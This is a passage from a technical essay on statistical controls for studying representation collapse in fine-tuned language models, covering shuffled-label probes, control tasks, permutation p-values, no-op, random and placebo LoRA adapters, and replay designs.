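These figures aren't quite comparable, because .488 is an average over all the layers tested and the true-label scores come from the best layer. With shuffled labels, the best-layer scores ranged from .497 to .622, and each model's average over the four styles was between .54 and .57. Using these scores, the gap between true and shuffled labels is about .14 to .21, instead of .22 to .28. The shuffled scores above .5 may well be due to chance. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, chance alone moves an AUROC by about .04 in either direction, and picking the best of a dozen or more layers tends to select scores that chance has raised. In general,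 the shuffled-label classifier has to go through every selection step that the real one did.

### Why training accuracy misleads

Probe scores must come from held-out data because a linear classifier can fit meaningless labels perfectly if its inputs have enough dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, it can separate up to $d+1$ points under any labelling, provided the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on).

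The proof is short. Give each of $d+1$ points an extra coordinate of 1, so that the classifier's bias becomes one more weight, and stack the points as the rows of a square matrix $X$. General position makes $X$ invertible. For any list $y$ of labels, written as $+1$ and $-1$, the weights

$$w=X^{-1}y$$

then reproduce every label exactly. In a plane, where $d=2$, a straight line can separate the corners of a triangle under all eight labellings. With four points the guarantee fails, since no line separates the corners of a square when opposite corners share a label. The ability fades gradually after that. At $2(d+1)$ points in general position, a linear classifier can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

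Mishra and colleagues had 800 training answers, and their smallest model has 2,304 dimensions. A classifier with no penalty on large weights could therefore have reached 100% training accuracy on any shuffle of those labels. They used a penalty, which makes a perfect fit less likely, but training accuracy would still have been very weak evidence of whether the hidden states encode medical truth.

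A real loss of dimensions can weaken a probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels. Razdaibiedina and colleagues found that their sentence representations typically lay in about 20 dimensions, where the guarantee of memorisation covers only 21 examples. Training accuracy on shuffled labels therefore gives some rough information about how many dimensions the hidden states span, though it doesn't measure what they encode.

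### Measures that use no labels

Shuffling the labels does not test effective rank, which is computed without labels. If a massive activation or a change of template lowered the effective rank, this check would not reveal the cause.

An unpenalised linear classifier also cannot stand in for effective rank. When the toy model's eigenvalues went from 2, 1, 1, 0 to 4, 1, 1, 0, its effective rank fell, but a linear classifier can still fit every labelling it could fit before, by shrinking the weight on the stretched direction. Linear separability, like plain rank, depends on which directions have any variance at all. Penalising large weights changes this somewhat, because a classifier needs large weights to use a low-variance direction, but the result then depends on the penalty as well as on the model.

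The check can test a measure that uses labels, such as domain separability, which is how well a classifier can tell from a hidden state whether its text came from, say, mathematics or law. If separability changes after fine-tuning, the shuffled classifier gives the level that the same amount of data and the same settings produce without any real domains. The researcher should shuffle the labels of whole texts, because tokens from one text share a domain and shuffling labels token by token would create a much more disorderly labelling than the real one.

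### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a stricter comparison called a control task. It assigns each word one random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, in both the training and held-out sets. A classifier can then succeed on held-out text by recognising the word and recalling its label. Ordinary shuffling leaves no rule that a classifier could apply to held-out data, so its held-out score stays near chance however well it memorises.

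The selectivity of a classifier is the difference between its two held-out scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{score on true labels}-\text{score on control labels}.$$

A classifier that scores high on the true labels but has low selectivity may have learned a list of words, so its score is weak evidence that the hidden states represent grammar or meaning.

Random labels can be assigned by a property other than the word, if a classifier might exploit that property. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, were concerned about a token's position in the reasoning. They had two models write out their reasoning on 25 kinds of question, then copied the hidden state of each reasoning token into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They recorded whether the copied state led to the right answer and trained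 classifiers to predict that outcome. States from earlier tokens led to the right answer more often, so a classifier could score well just by detecting a state's position.

The first control assigned each position one fixed random label, drawn to preserve the overall success rate. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was .836 on the true labels and .615 on the control labels, a difference, or selectivity, of .221. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were .796, .599 and .197. AUROC on the true labels and selectivity can rank tasks in opposite orders. With LLaMA, the classifier for multistep arithmetic scored higher on the true labels than the one for film recommendations (.879 to .792) but had lower selectivity (.132 to .229).

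### When both scores fall together

Subtracting the control score can also hide a change. Suppose, in an invented example, that a classifier predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb. A researcher measures it before and after fine-tuning, with both kinds of control:

| Held-out accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | .92 | .86 |
| Control task (one random label per word) | .75 | .69 |
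| Ordinary shuffling | .50 | .50 |
| Selectivity | .17 | .17 |
| True labels minus ordinary shuffling | .42 | .36 |

Selectivity has not changed, so the six-point fall may seem spurious. Ordinary shuffling makes the fall look real, because the score on shuffled labels had no room to drop.

The drop in both scores could come from the procedure. If fine-tuning shrank all the hidden states, a fixed penalty on weights would constrain both classifiers more, and they would do worse even though no information was lost. Choosing a new penalty for each model would then restore both scores. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the penalty by cross-validation within the training data and gave each control classifier the same penalty as its counterpart trained on real labels. They also rescaled every dimension to the same spread, which removes this particular problem.

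But a real loss of dimensions could produce the same table. Storing an arbitrary label for each of thousands of words takes many directions, so a model that has lost some of them should do worse on the control task. If the same loss makes nouns and verbs harder to tell apart, both scores fall, and selectivity subtracts the effect the researcher was looking for. A third possibility is that the fine-tuned model mixes more context into each hidden state, which makes individual words harder to recognise without reducing the number of directions.

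One way to investigate is to keep only the base model's $k$ largest directions of variance and retrain both classifiers, lowering $k$ until the control accuracy reaches .69. If the true accuracy is then close to .86, lost directions would be enough to explain the table. Other explanations could also fit, and the directions that fine-tuning weakens may not be the ones with the least variance.

Accuracy fell by six points on both the true and control labels, but the two losses may not be equally serious. The error rate rose by three quarters on the true labels, from 8% to 14%, and by about a quarter on the control labels, from 25% to 31%. It seems safer to report both accuracies than to report only selectivity, the difference between them.

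### Shuffling within groups

Ordinary shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the texts, including known links that don't interest the researcher. Restricted shuffling moves labels only among examples that share some feature, which preserves the link between that feature and the labels. The control classifier can still use the feature, so any advantage the real classifier has over it must come from something else.

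For their second control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real outcomes among hidden states at the same position. Each position kept its exact success rate, but the questions that succeeded there were random. The control AUROC averaged .552 for LLaMA and .532 for Qwen. An ordinary shuffle would have given about .5, so position adds only a few hundredths on average.

Position adds far more for some tasks. On multistep arithmetic, LLaMA's restricted control reached about .70, compared with .879 with true labels, so position could account for roughly half of the apparent advantage over chance. With ordinary shuffling, all of that advantage would have seemed to come from the hidden state's usefulness. The restricted selectivity was still positive for all 50 classifiers, although it was only .042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions.

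He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, matched on several features at once. They studied the readout matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns a model's last hidden state into a score for each token. At 32 checkpoints in the pretraining of Pythia-160M, they trained linear classifiers to tell from a row whether its token belonged to a category of meaning, such as nouns for animals. Although they used weights from pretraining, the shuffling would work the same way on hidden states after fine-tuning.

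Rows might cluster because their tokens are common, or short, or begin with a space. To test this, He and colleagues shuffled the category labels only among tokens in the same bins for frequency, length, row size, spacing and type of character. They also ran a control that replaced each category with random tokens from the same bins. At the start of training, the real classifiers did about as well as the controls. By step 512, their median accuracy was .170 above the 95th percentile of the stronger control, and by the end of training it was .272 above. These features are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

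For domain separability, the obvious features to match are text length, token position and chat template. The domains must overlap on these features. If every mathematics text is shorter than every legal one, each length bin contains a single domain, so shuffling labels within bins changes nothing and the control scores as well as the real classifier. The researcher then can't tell whether the classifier detects domain or length, and would have to collect different texts.

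### Permutation p-values

Many shuffles together give a p-value. If $m$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number that score at least as high as the true labels, then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator of the permutation p-value count the true labelling as one of the possible arrangements, which limits how small the p-value can be. He et al. used 20 shuffles per category, so their smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about .048, however far the true score exceeded the shuffled scores. They therefore treat the comparison as a check for confounds.

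With 20 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/21, and this limit matters more when there are many tests. The study tested 35 categories. Even if none were encoded in the hidden states, each would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 of its shuffles, so one or two would be expected to succeed by luck. Each category would need at least 699 shuffles to keep the overall error rate at 5% with the Bonferroni correction, which divides .05 by 35. This is practical for a linear classifier on saved hidden states, because the language model runs only once.

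Low p-values before and after fine-tuning show that both sets of hidden states contain information about the labels, but not whether the amount changed. To test for a change, the researcher can keep the labels fixed and toss a coin for each held-out text to decide whether to swap the two classifiers' predictions. The p-value comes from how often repeating this procedure produces a difference between the classifiers at least as large as the real one. Predictions for texts on the same question should be swapped together.

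### What a chance-level control leaves open

A classifier that learns only text length from the real labels will still score at chance when trained on shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the link between label and length along with the link between label and truth. Mishra and colleagues take their shuffled-label result to confirm that their classifier detects correctness. However, their appendix reports that the language model that rewrote the answers tended to make correct ones longer. A classifier given only the word count scored .60 to .77 on the rewritten texts, and shuffling the labels could not have revealed whether their classifier also relied on length.

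They addressed the problem differently, by returning to the original wording of the examination answers, where word count scores .52. The classifiers still averaged .653, so length does not fully explain their performance. It may explain part of the higher scores on the rewritten texts, though the two sets also differ in style. A study of collapse could be misled if fine-tuning makes the model represent length less clearly. The classifier's score would then fall with no loss of medical knowledge, while the shuffled control would be at chance both before and after fine-tuning.

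A shuffled-label control can also miss overlap between the training and test sets. In the main analysis by He and colleagues, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a close variant in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". Shuffling labels token by token gives these variants unrelated labels, so the overlap helps the real classifier but not the shuffled one. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the median accuracy at the end of training fell only from .874 to .841. But accuracy for one category, nouns for relations, fell to exactly .500 at every checkpoint, because its earlier score had come entirely from the variants. A control task that assigned one random label to each word and all its variants would have revealed the overlap, because the control classifier would have benefited too.

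A classifier may find a real signal in a model's hidden states that has nothing to do with training. He and colleagues also trained classifiers on hidden states for tasks such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. With shuffled labels, the classifiers scored below .56 on the main tasks and reached .585 on one further set. But with true labels, they already scored .86 to .89 on three number tasks at step 0, when Pythia-6.9B had random weights. This is probably because even a random network gives different tokens different hidden states, so the classifier itself can learn a rough value for each number. A score like this is therefore poor evidence, if it survives fine-tuning, that the model has kept its understanding of numbers. Running the same classifier on an untrained copy of the model shows how high it can score without any training of the model, which the shuffled-label control does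 not measure.

### Shuffling something else

The phrase "shuffled-label probes" is loose enough to cover two other tests, which answer different questions. In the first, the researcher shuffles the labels of the future task and trains the fine-tuned model on them. The model can then improve only by memorising, so the test measures how fast it can absorb arbitrary facts, which may differ from how fast it learns a task with a pattern. (Scrambling the data of the earlier fine-tuning stage is different again, since that changes the model under study.)

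The second test shuffles the pairing between collapse scores and later results. In Liu and colleagues' table for Qwen2.5-1.5B, effective rank and the future-task score put the six checkpoints in the same order. Only one of the 720 possible pairings would match this well, which would give a p-value of about .001. That p-value is far too low, because each checkpoint was trained from the one before. Two unrelated quantities that both decline with training would agree nearly as well, and only the final refresh stage departs from a steady decline.

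He and colleagues handle a similar problem by shifting one series of measurements in time relative to the other and wrapping the end round to the beginning. This preserves the shape of each series and breaks only their alignment. Six checkpoints allow only six alignments, including the real one, so the p-value could never be lower than 1/6. A convincing version of this test would need many independent training runs and would shuffle whole runs.

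## Adapters that should have no effect

Shuffling a probe classifier's labels leaves the language model itself unchanged. To find out whether fine-tuning narrowed the hidden states, and whether the content of the training was responsible, a researcher needs other versions of the model to compare. Liu and colleagues propose "matched-token no-op adapters" for this but never define them. At least three different controls could fit the name:

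| Adapter | Change to the weights | Training | If diversity appears to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact no-op | None | None, or steps that change nothing | The measuring procedure has a fault |
| Random | Random, scaled to a trained adapter | None | A disturbance of that size is enough |
| Placebo | Learned | Same tokens and steps, useful pairing broken | Training is enough without the pairing |

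According to the preprint, the claim is weaker if a no-op adapter produces the same signal, but which claim is weaker depends on the adapter. An exact no-op leaves the model unchanged, so any fall in effective rank comes from the procedure, which undermines claim A, that diversity fell. A random or placebo adapter changes the hidden states and may really make them less diverse. If one of these adapters produces the same fall as the real training, claim B is weaker because the fall can occur without the training content, but claim A is unaffected. Claim C could also still be true, since a narrowing that any training causes might make later learning harder.

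### Exact no-op adapters

A LoRA adapter usually starts with $B$ at zero and random numbers in $A$, so its contribution $sBA$ is zero until the first training step. Saving this untrained adapter and measuring it as if it were a fine-tuned checkpoint tests the loading and measurement code. Running the whole fine-tuning stage with a learning rate of zero also tests the training code.

It is also possible to run the stage at its normal learning rate and still change nothing. Write the layer's output as $y=Wx+sBAx$ and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Then

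$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=s\,g\,(Ax)^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=s\,B^\top g\,x^\top .$$

If $A$ and $B$ both start at zero, the adapter never changes, however many tokens it processes, because both gradients are zero at every step. This may be the most literal reading of "matched-token no-op". If only $B$ starts at zero, the first gradient is generally nonzero and the adapter begins to learn.

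When a model is fine-tuned in several stages, a zero learning rate and a zero adapter can produce different models. If the third stage continues training the second stage's adapter, a zero learning rate leaves that adapter unchanged, so the result should match the second checkpoint rather than the base model.

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (Ying, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a zero learning rate to isolate an adapter's effect. The study adapted models that take in video, audio and text so that the models' hidden states would better predict the brain activity of four people watching the television series *Friends*. A separate readout turned the hidden states into predictions for 1,000 brain regions. In the control run, the adapter's learning rate was zero, but the readout trained for the same 1,429 steps. On the main model, Qwen3-Omni, the average correlation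 between predicted and measured activity was .2907 for the control and .3263 with a trained adapter. Both runs trained the readout, so readout training cannot explain the .0356 difference. The same design would suit a study of collapse in which fine-tuning changes something besides the adapter, such as the token embeddings.

An adapter that is an exact no-op should reproduce the base model's hidden states almost perfectly, but only if the inputs have the same shape. When Ying and colleagues ran the same stretch of film through an unchanged model twice, the hidden states had a cosine similarity of 1.0000. When they ran a shorter stretch that began at the same point, the similarity over the shared part fell to about .96 for audio, .99 for video and .997 for text. In the one case they broke down by time, the audio similarity was lowest in the first 20 seconds, two minutes before the shorter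 stretch ended. They attribute the difference to rounding. The software divides up the arithmetic differently for inputs of different lengths, and this model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork.

Changing the batch size or padded length between checkpoints might move the metrics slightly even with no adapter. The no-op adapter has to go through exactly the same steps as the fine-tuned checkpoint, including any chat template, or it can't reveal an error in those steps. Many methods train the adapter on a copy of the base model compressed to 4-bit weights. If the researcher measured the original base model in 16 bits, a no-op adapter on the compressed copy will show how much of the apparent effect comes from compression.

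Passing this test does not establish claim A, because a metric dominated by one massive activation will give the same uninformative number with and without the zero adapter. A zero adapter also cannot reveal faults that arise only when the weights change. For example, merging a trained adapter into weights stored in bfloat16 loses any addition smaller than about 0.2% of the weight it is added to, an error that cannot occur when every addition is zero.

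A restoration check covers some of this gap. The researcher attaches the trained adapter, removes it, and confirms that the base model is back to its original state. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) verified that a small code-writing model's output after removal matched the original byte for byte. The check needs to be stricter for hidden states, because they can change slightly without changing the generated text. It is most useful when the software merges the adapter into the base weights and later subtracts it, since rounding can make the subtraction inexact.

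### Random adapters

An untrained adapter can lower the usual measures of diversity if it is large enough. Suppose a layer's hidden states have a variance of 1 in each of 300 directions, and an untrained rank-8 adapter adds a variance of 10 to eight of them. Total variance rises by only 27%, but the participation ratio falls from 300 to about 115 and the effective rank from 300 to about 218. A researcher who saw this fall only in a fine-tuned model could easily attribute it to the content of the training data, such as mathematics or safety examples.

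The evidence here doesn't show whether random adapters of realistic size do this in language models, because none of the adapter studies cited in this section measured representation collapse in their controls. The closest evidence is about the direction in which adapters move the hidden states.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 17 tasks in each of 18 language models. For each LoRA they also trained a "shift adapter", which adds one constant vector per layer to every hidden state. The average change made by the trained LoRA had a cosine of .64 with the change made by the shift adapter. The cosine was .06 for a LoRA with random weights, so the similarity evidently came from training. On nine behaviours, such as answering in French, the figures were .53 for the trained LoRA and .07 for the random one.

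In a comparison that matters more for collapse, Gröger and colleagues also measured the cosine between the change for each input and that adapter's own average change. On the tasks, it was .91 for the trained LoRA and .84 for the random one. On the behaviours, the values were further apart, at .84 and .66. So even a random adapter moves most inputs in roughly the same direction, though not in the direction that helps with the task.

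Their decomposition of an adapter's effect suggests why. If the inputs to a weight matrix have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the vector that an update $\Delta W$ adds has an average squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta W z\rVert^2=\lVert\Delta W\mu\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top\big).$$

The first term is the part shared by all inputs, and the second is the part that varies. If $\Delta W$ has no preferred direction, the two terms are on average in the ratio of $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ to $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. When the inputs have a large shared component, most of what a random adapter adds is therefore shared too. Raw anisotropy could then rise after fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to the training data. A shared shift affects effective rank less.

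Random adapters can also supply a baseline for another of the preprint's metrics, the overlap between updates from different stages. Liu and colleagues take the top $k$ output directions of each stage's update and score the overlap between two stages' sets from 0 to 1. For two random sets in $d$ dimensions, the expected score is $k/d$. Their adapters have rank 16, so $k$ is at most 16. For a matrix with 1,536 outputs, the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden states, the overlap expected by chance is therefore at most about 0.01.

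The reported overlaps for that model are far higher, rising from .24 after general instruction tuning to .51 after safety tuning. Random directions clearly don't explain these scores, but the scores might still reflect output directions that any training would use, which only a placebo could test. The .24 is also puzzling because general instruction tuning was the first stage, so there was no earlier update for it to overlap with.

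### Matching the size of the change

A random adapter is a fair control only if it disturbs the model about as much as the trained one does. The easiest quantity to match is the norm of the weight update $\Delta W$, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. But two updates with the same norm can move the hidden states by very different amounts, because the movement also depends on which inputs the update responds to.

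Suppose inputs have 100 dimensions, with an average squared size of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of the others. A rank-1 update with norm 1 that responds only to the large direction adds a vector with an average squared length of 100. One that responds to a random direction adds a vector with an average squared length of about 2. The random adapter would need roughly seven times the weight norm to move the hidden states as far. If training tends to find the large direction, a random control with the same norm will move the hidden states much too little, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the size of the change does not matter.

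Comparing weights is also an unreliable way to tell whether adapters have similar effects. Ying and colleagues trained adapters on the same data from 15 random starting points. The weight updates from two starting points were almost at right angles, with a cosine of .026, because each update can respond only to directions in its own $A$, which starts random and changes little in training. But by the layer from which they took features for the readout, the changes to the hidden states had a cosine of .860. They conclude that adapters should be compared on activations, and the same reasoning suggests matching controls on activations too.

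The researcher can run both adapters on a separate set of texts, measure how far each one moves the hidden states at each layer, and rescale the random adapter until the distances match. The researcher needs to adjust the layers in order, because a change at one layer alters the input to the next.

Two adapters that move the hidden states equally far may still affect effective rank differently, because only the part of a movement that varies between inputs can affect it. Gröger and colleagues found that the part shared across inputs made up 83% of the squared movement for LoRA adapters on the 17 tasks. If all movements had the same length, this share would equal the square of the cosine with the average movement, and for the trained adapter it does ($.91^2=.83$). The random adapter's cosine of .84 would then imply a share of about 71%. At equal total movement, its varying part would be 1.7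 times as large as the trained adapter's (29% against 17%). The random adapter might narrow the hidden states more for that reason alone, so controls should match the two parts separately where possible.

Another solution is to build the control from the trained adapter. Multiply the trained update by a random rotation $R$ of the output space. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so

$$\lVert R\,\Delta W z\rVert=\lVert\Delta W z\rVert$$

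for every input $z$. The rotated adapter has the same rank and weight norm, and it adds a vector of the same length for every input, divided in the same way between shared and varying parts. Only the directions in which it writes are random. These equalities are exact only for identical inputs to the matrix, so later layers may still need rescaling.

Randomly rotating the adapter would directly test the preprint's theory that successive stages keep adding variance to directions that are already large, because the rotation mostly destroys the adapter's alignment with those directions. If the rotated adapter lowered effective rank just as much, the reuse of directions would be an unlikely cause. But the rotated adapter still responds to inputs as it was trained to, so it is a weaker test of claim B than a fully random adapter.

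### Placebo adapters

A placebo adapter includes the effects of optimisation that a random adapter lacks, such as any tendency of gradient descent to favour a few directions regardless of the data. The researcher trains it on the same material with the same settings, but first removes the relationship the model was meant to learn. For a classification task, the researcher does this by shuffling the labels among the texts.

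Shuffling long answers leaves the model more to learn than it seems to. If a researcher assigns the solutions of mathematics problems to other problems, each solution is still coherent mathematics, and the model can learn to predict most of its words from the words before them. Such a placebo also still teaches vocabulary, style and length. If it narrows the hidden states as much as the real data does, the pairing of problems with their solutions is not the cause, but training on mathematical text may be. A run on the same number of tokens of general instruction data, which the preprint includes as a separate comparison, would help to show whether it is.

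İşcan's study is a useful model for the design. İşcan tested whether small code models learn to repair programs from information about their errors, and fixed the decision rules in advance. He trained the real adapter on 1,964 examples, each combining a programming task, a failed program and a description of the error. He trained the placebo on the same number of examples, but reassigned the error descriptions to other tasks using a derangement, a shuffle that leaves no item in its original place. An ordinary shuffle leaves one item in place on average. The error types kept their frequencies, and the optimisation settings were identical.

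A placebo can remove too much, as happened in a second part of the study, which put the error information in the prompt instead of the weights. In the pilot, the placebo prompt left out the task as well as the facts about the error, so almost any real prompt would have looked good beside it. İşcan noticed this and restored the task before the later comparisons.

A placebo adapter needs to match the real one in training tokens and optimisation steps as well as in rank. Liu and colleagues report that collapse grows with the number of tokens in a stage, so a shorter placebo would make the real content seem more harmful than it is. The same number of tokens can give different numbers of steps if the batch sizes differ. If the loss is computed only on the answers, the number of answer tokens should match too.

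When Ying and colleagues gave each person a separate adapter trained only on that person's data, the score fell by .0019 compared with the shared adapter. The likely cause was the extra training rather than specialising on one person, because a control with the same extra training, but not restricted to one person's data, lost a similar amount. In another comparison, a second pass through the same data lowered the score by .0147 at one learning rate and .0047 at another.

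Training two adapters for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee that their weights will change by the same amount. If $n$ steps of equal length all go in the same direction, they move the weights $n$ step lengths from the starting point, but if their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel and the distance is only about $\sqrt n$ step lengths. After 1,600 steps, one adapter could therefore be 40 times as far from its starting point as the other. Real training lies somewhere between these extremes, and it is hard to predict whether a placebo will move more or less than its counterpart.

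If the placebo stops training when it reaches the right size, the number of training steps will no longer match, and rescaling it afterwards would produce weights that no training run had reached. Small rescalings may be tolerable. Gröger and colleagues found that a trained shift adapter kept at least 90% of its benefit when scaled by a factor of 0.80 to 1.34, although LoRA adapters could be more sensitive. It seems best to first report the placebo trained for an equal number of steps, including the size of its movement, and then report a rescaled version.

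### Placebos that help and placebos that harm

The results from existing placebos make it hard to treat them as neutral. İşcan tested each model version on 40 hard programming tasks, with four attempts per task, and counted a task as passed if at least one attempt passed the public tests. The model passed 8 tasks with the real adapter, 8 with no adapter and 10 with the placebo. The placebo's lead is small, and even if the two adapters differed only on those two tasks, an exact one-sided test in the placebo's favour would give a p-value of .25.

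These results don't show that the three versions are equally good, and İşcan did not test for equivalence. Under the study's rules, a win over the placebo could count as an effect of content only after the real adapter had beaten the unmodified model, which it did not. The same order makes sense when testing for collapse, because a placebo can help explain a drop in diversity only if fine-tuning has lowered diversity relative to an exact no-op.

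The brain study produced a much larger effect, in the other direction. Ying and colleagues used real brain recordings as targets but shifted them by 7 to 55 hours of scanning time, so they no longer matched the film. Shifting the recordings preserved how activity rises and falls from moment to moment, which shuffling individual time points would have destroyed. After training, they refitted the readout on correctly aligned data so the scores would reflect the hidden states and not a badly trained readout.

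| Targets during training | Adapter learning rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Normal | .3263 |
| Aligned | Zero | .2907 |
| Misaligned | Zero | .2617 |
| Misaligned | Normal | .1874 |

The adapter trained on misaligned targets scored about 0.07 below its zero-learning-rate control and did worse in 996 of the 1,000 brain regions. Each score comes from a single run, but the gap is about 95 times the variation between random starting points with aligned targets. Misaligned runs might vary more, though probably not by enough to explain the gap.

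The table includes a third row because some layers outside the adapter also trained on the misaligned targets, and the final refit did not replace them. Those layers alone caused a drop of about .03. Comparing the placebo with the ordinary control would have shown a drop of about .10, all of which would have seemed to come from the adapter. When anything besides the adapter is trainable, a placebo therefore needs its own exact no-op, run on the same misaligned data.

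Ying and colleagues had expected some damage, since an adapter that fits targets unrelated to its input moves the hidden states towards noise. But they also cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who trained image-recognition models partly on human EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp), as evidence that shuffled targets can sometimes reproduce much of the reported benefit. In such cases, extra training or a noisy second objective may itself be useful.

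A placebo could plausibly increase or reduce representation collapse. When labels are unrelated to the texts, the only general rule to learn is how common each label is. Giving every text the same prediction depends less on telling the texts apart, so the hidden states would tend to narrow. With enough repetition, however, the model can start to memorise the arbitrary labels, which requires distinguishing individual texts, and the hidden states might spread out again. The same placebo could therefore appear to cause collapse after one pass through the data but not after ten.

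Subtracting the placebo's result from the real one can therefore mislead. In the brain study, the real adapter beat the placebo by .1389, nearly four times its gain of .0356 over the unadapted model. Most of that difference came from the placebo making the model worse. In a study of collapse, a placebo that severely narrowed the hidden states could make real fine-tuning seem to preserve diversity even though the fine-tuning had reduced it. Researchers need to compare both adapters with an exact no-op before comparing them with each other.

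## Replaying unrelated data

Replay swaps only a small part of the training data in a stage, whereas a placebo adapter breaks the useful pairing throughout. Replay can therefore show whether a slightly different mix of content would have narrowed the hidden states as much. Liu and colleagues give no separate results for random-domain replay, their version of this check. They say more about replay as a remedy, in which general data or data from previous stages makes up 5, 10 or 20% of each stage and the total number of tokens stays fixed.

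### Remedy and control

Developers who use replay as a remedy choose data that should preserve the model's existing abilities and judge the replay by whether those abilities survive. This approach often works. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in base and instruction-tuned models. A control instead needs data with no particular connection to the earlier training stages. If that data works as well as data from those stages, the benefit probably doesn't come from rehearsing old material.

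A random sample of general text isn't a good control. *GeRe* (2025) replays 1,000 arbitrarily chosen texts from SlimPajama, a public collection modelled on Llama's training data, while a model learns 15 datasets in turn. The collection resembles what the model saw in pretraining, so replaying even random texts from it may rehearse old abilities. For a control, the researcher would instead pick whole domains at random, such as patents or recipes, and exclude any that appeared in an earlier training stage.

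Replaying data from one random domain is probably not enough. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjusted the amount of replay from each source according to how much the model had forgotten, and found that replay concentrated on the sources most vulnerable to forgetting. If sources differ this much, a single random domain could look useful or useless by chance.

### The dilution confound

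With a fixed token budget, every replayed token takes the place of a target token. In a stage of 100 million tokens, 10% replay leaves 90 million tokens of target data. The hidden states might then narrow less simply because the model trained on less target data.

How much of replay's benefit dilution could explain depends on how collapse grows during a stage. The preprint's mathematics stage lowered effective rank by .05 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the fall is proportional to the number of target tokens, replacing 10% of them with replay data would reduce the fall to .045 by dilution alone, which would barely show in figures rounded to two decimals. If the fall grows with the square of the number of target tokens, dilution would reduce it to about .04. Dilution could therefore easily explain a small benefit from replay, but is unlikely to explain a halving of the fall.

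An alternative is to keep all the target data and add replay to it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) points out that a replay fraction of $\rho$ then requires $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many training steps. A stage of 100 million tokens grows to about 111 million with 10% replay and to 125 million with 20%. This avoids a shortage of target data but adds training, which may itself increase collapse.

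Keeping the target data fixed doesn't guarantee that the model learns the target equally well, either. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, trained three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, plus up to 80,000 unrelated web texts. They then ran other web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the first few tokens. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's hidden states made it write text resembling the false documents, so the difference contained information about the training content.

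Adding even one unrelated text for every ten documents substantially weakened the trace. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace dropped to the baseline level, but the model also learned the false facts less well, even though it had seen just as many documents about them. Training on fewer documents without replay also weakened both the trace and the learning of the false facts. Replay may therefore reduce the trace partly because the model learns the target data less well, even when the amount of that data is constant.

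This study is the closest evidence on dilution in hidden states, but the trace it measured is an average shift, which has little effect on effective rank. The study also had no arm that replayed related data.

### Four arms and what they would show

To separate dilution from the content of the replayed data, a researcher needs at least four versions of the same stage:

| Arm | Target tokens | Replayed tokens |
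|---|---|---|
| Full target | 100 million | None |
| Reduced target | 90 million | None |
| Related replay | 90 million | 10 million from earlier stages |
| Unrelated replay | 90 million | 10 million from random other domains |

If the replay arms put some replayed text in every batch, the reduced-target arm should keep the same number of steps and make each batch a tenth smaller. If replayed text fills whole batches, the reduced-target arm should drop those batches and fit the learning-rate schedule to the steps that remain. Stopping the full run after 90% of its steps would save effort but make a poor control, because developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the first 90% of steps account for 99% of the summed learning rate, so the shortened run would be almost identical to the full one.

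The replay arms should also differ only in domain. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces the stored answers to old prompts with answers the model generates. If the related arm used such answers and the unrelated arm used human-written ones, the comparison would mix the effect of domain with the effect of the answers' source.

The table below gives invented results, with the fall in effective rank in the full-target arm set to 100. The fall is assumed to be proportional to the number of target tokens, so the reduced arm always scores 90.

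| Full target | Reduced target | Related replay | Unrelated replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Replay helps only by dilution |
| 100 | 90 | 50 | 50 | Mixing in other text helps, whatever its domain |
| 100 | 90 | 50 | 90 | Rehearsing earlier material helps |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50 | New domains help more than earlier ones |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | Replayed tokens narrow the states as much as target tokens |

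The same result can count against the remedy but support claim B, that the content of the training caused the fall. When all three smaller arms score 90, replay is no better than training less. Yet both replay arms processed the full 100 million tokens, and the replayed tenth seems to have caused no narrowing, which mildly supports claim B. Claim B looks weaker in the last row, where swapping a tenth of the content made no difference.

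If mixing in a tenth of unrelated text halves the fall, it is hard to argue that any training of the same length would have narrowed the states equally. But the cause might then be how uniform the fine-tuning data is, rather than anything specific to mathematics or safety data.

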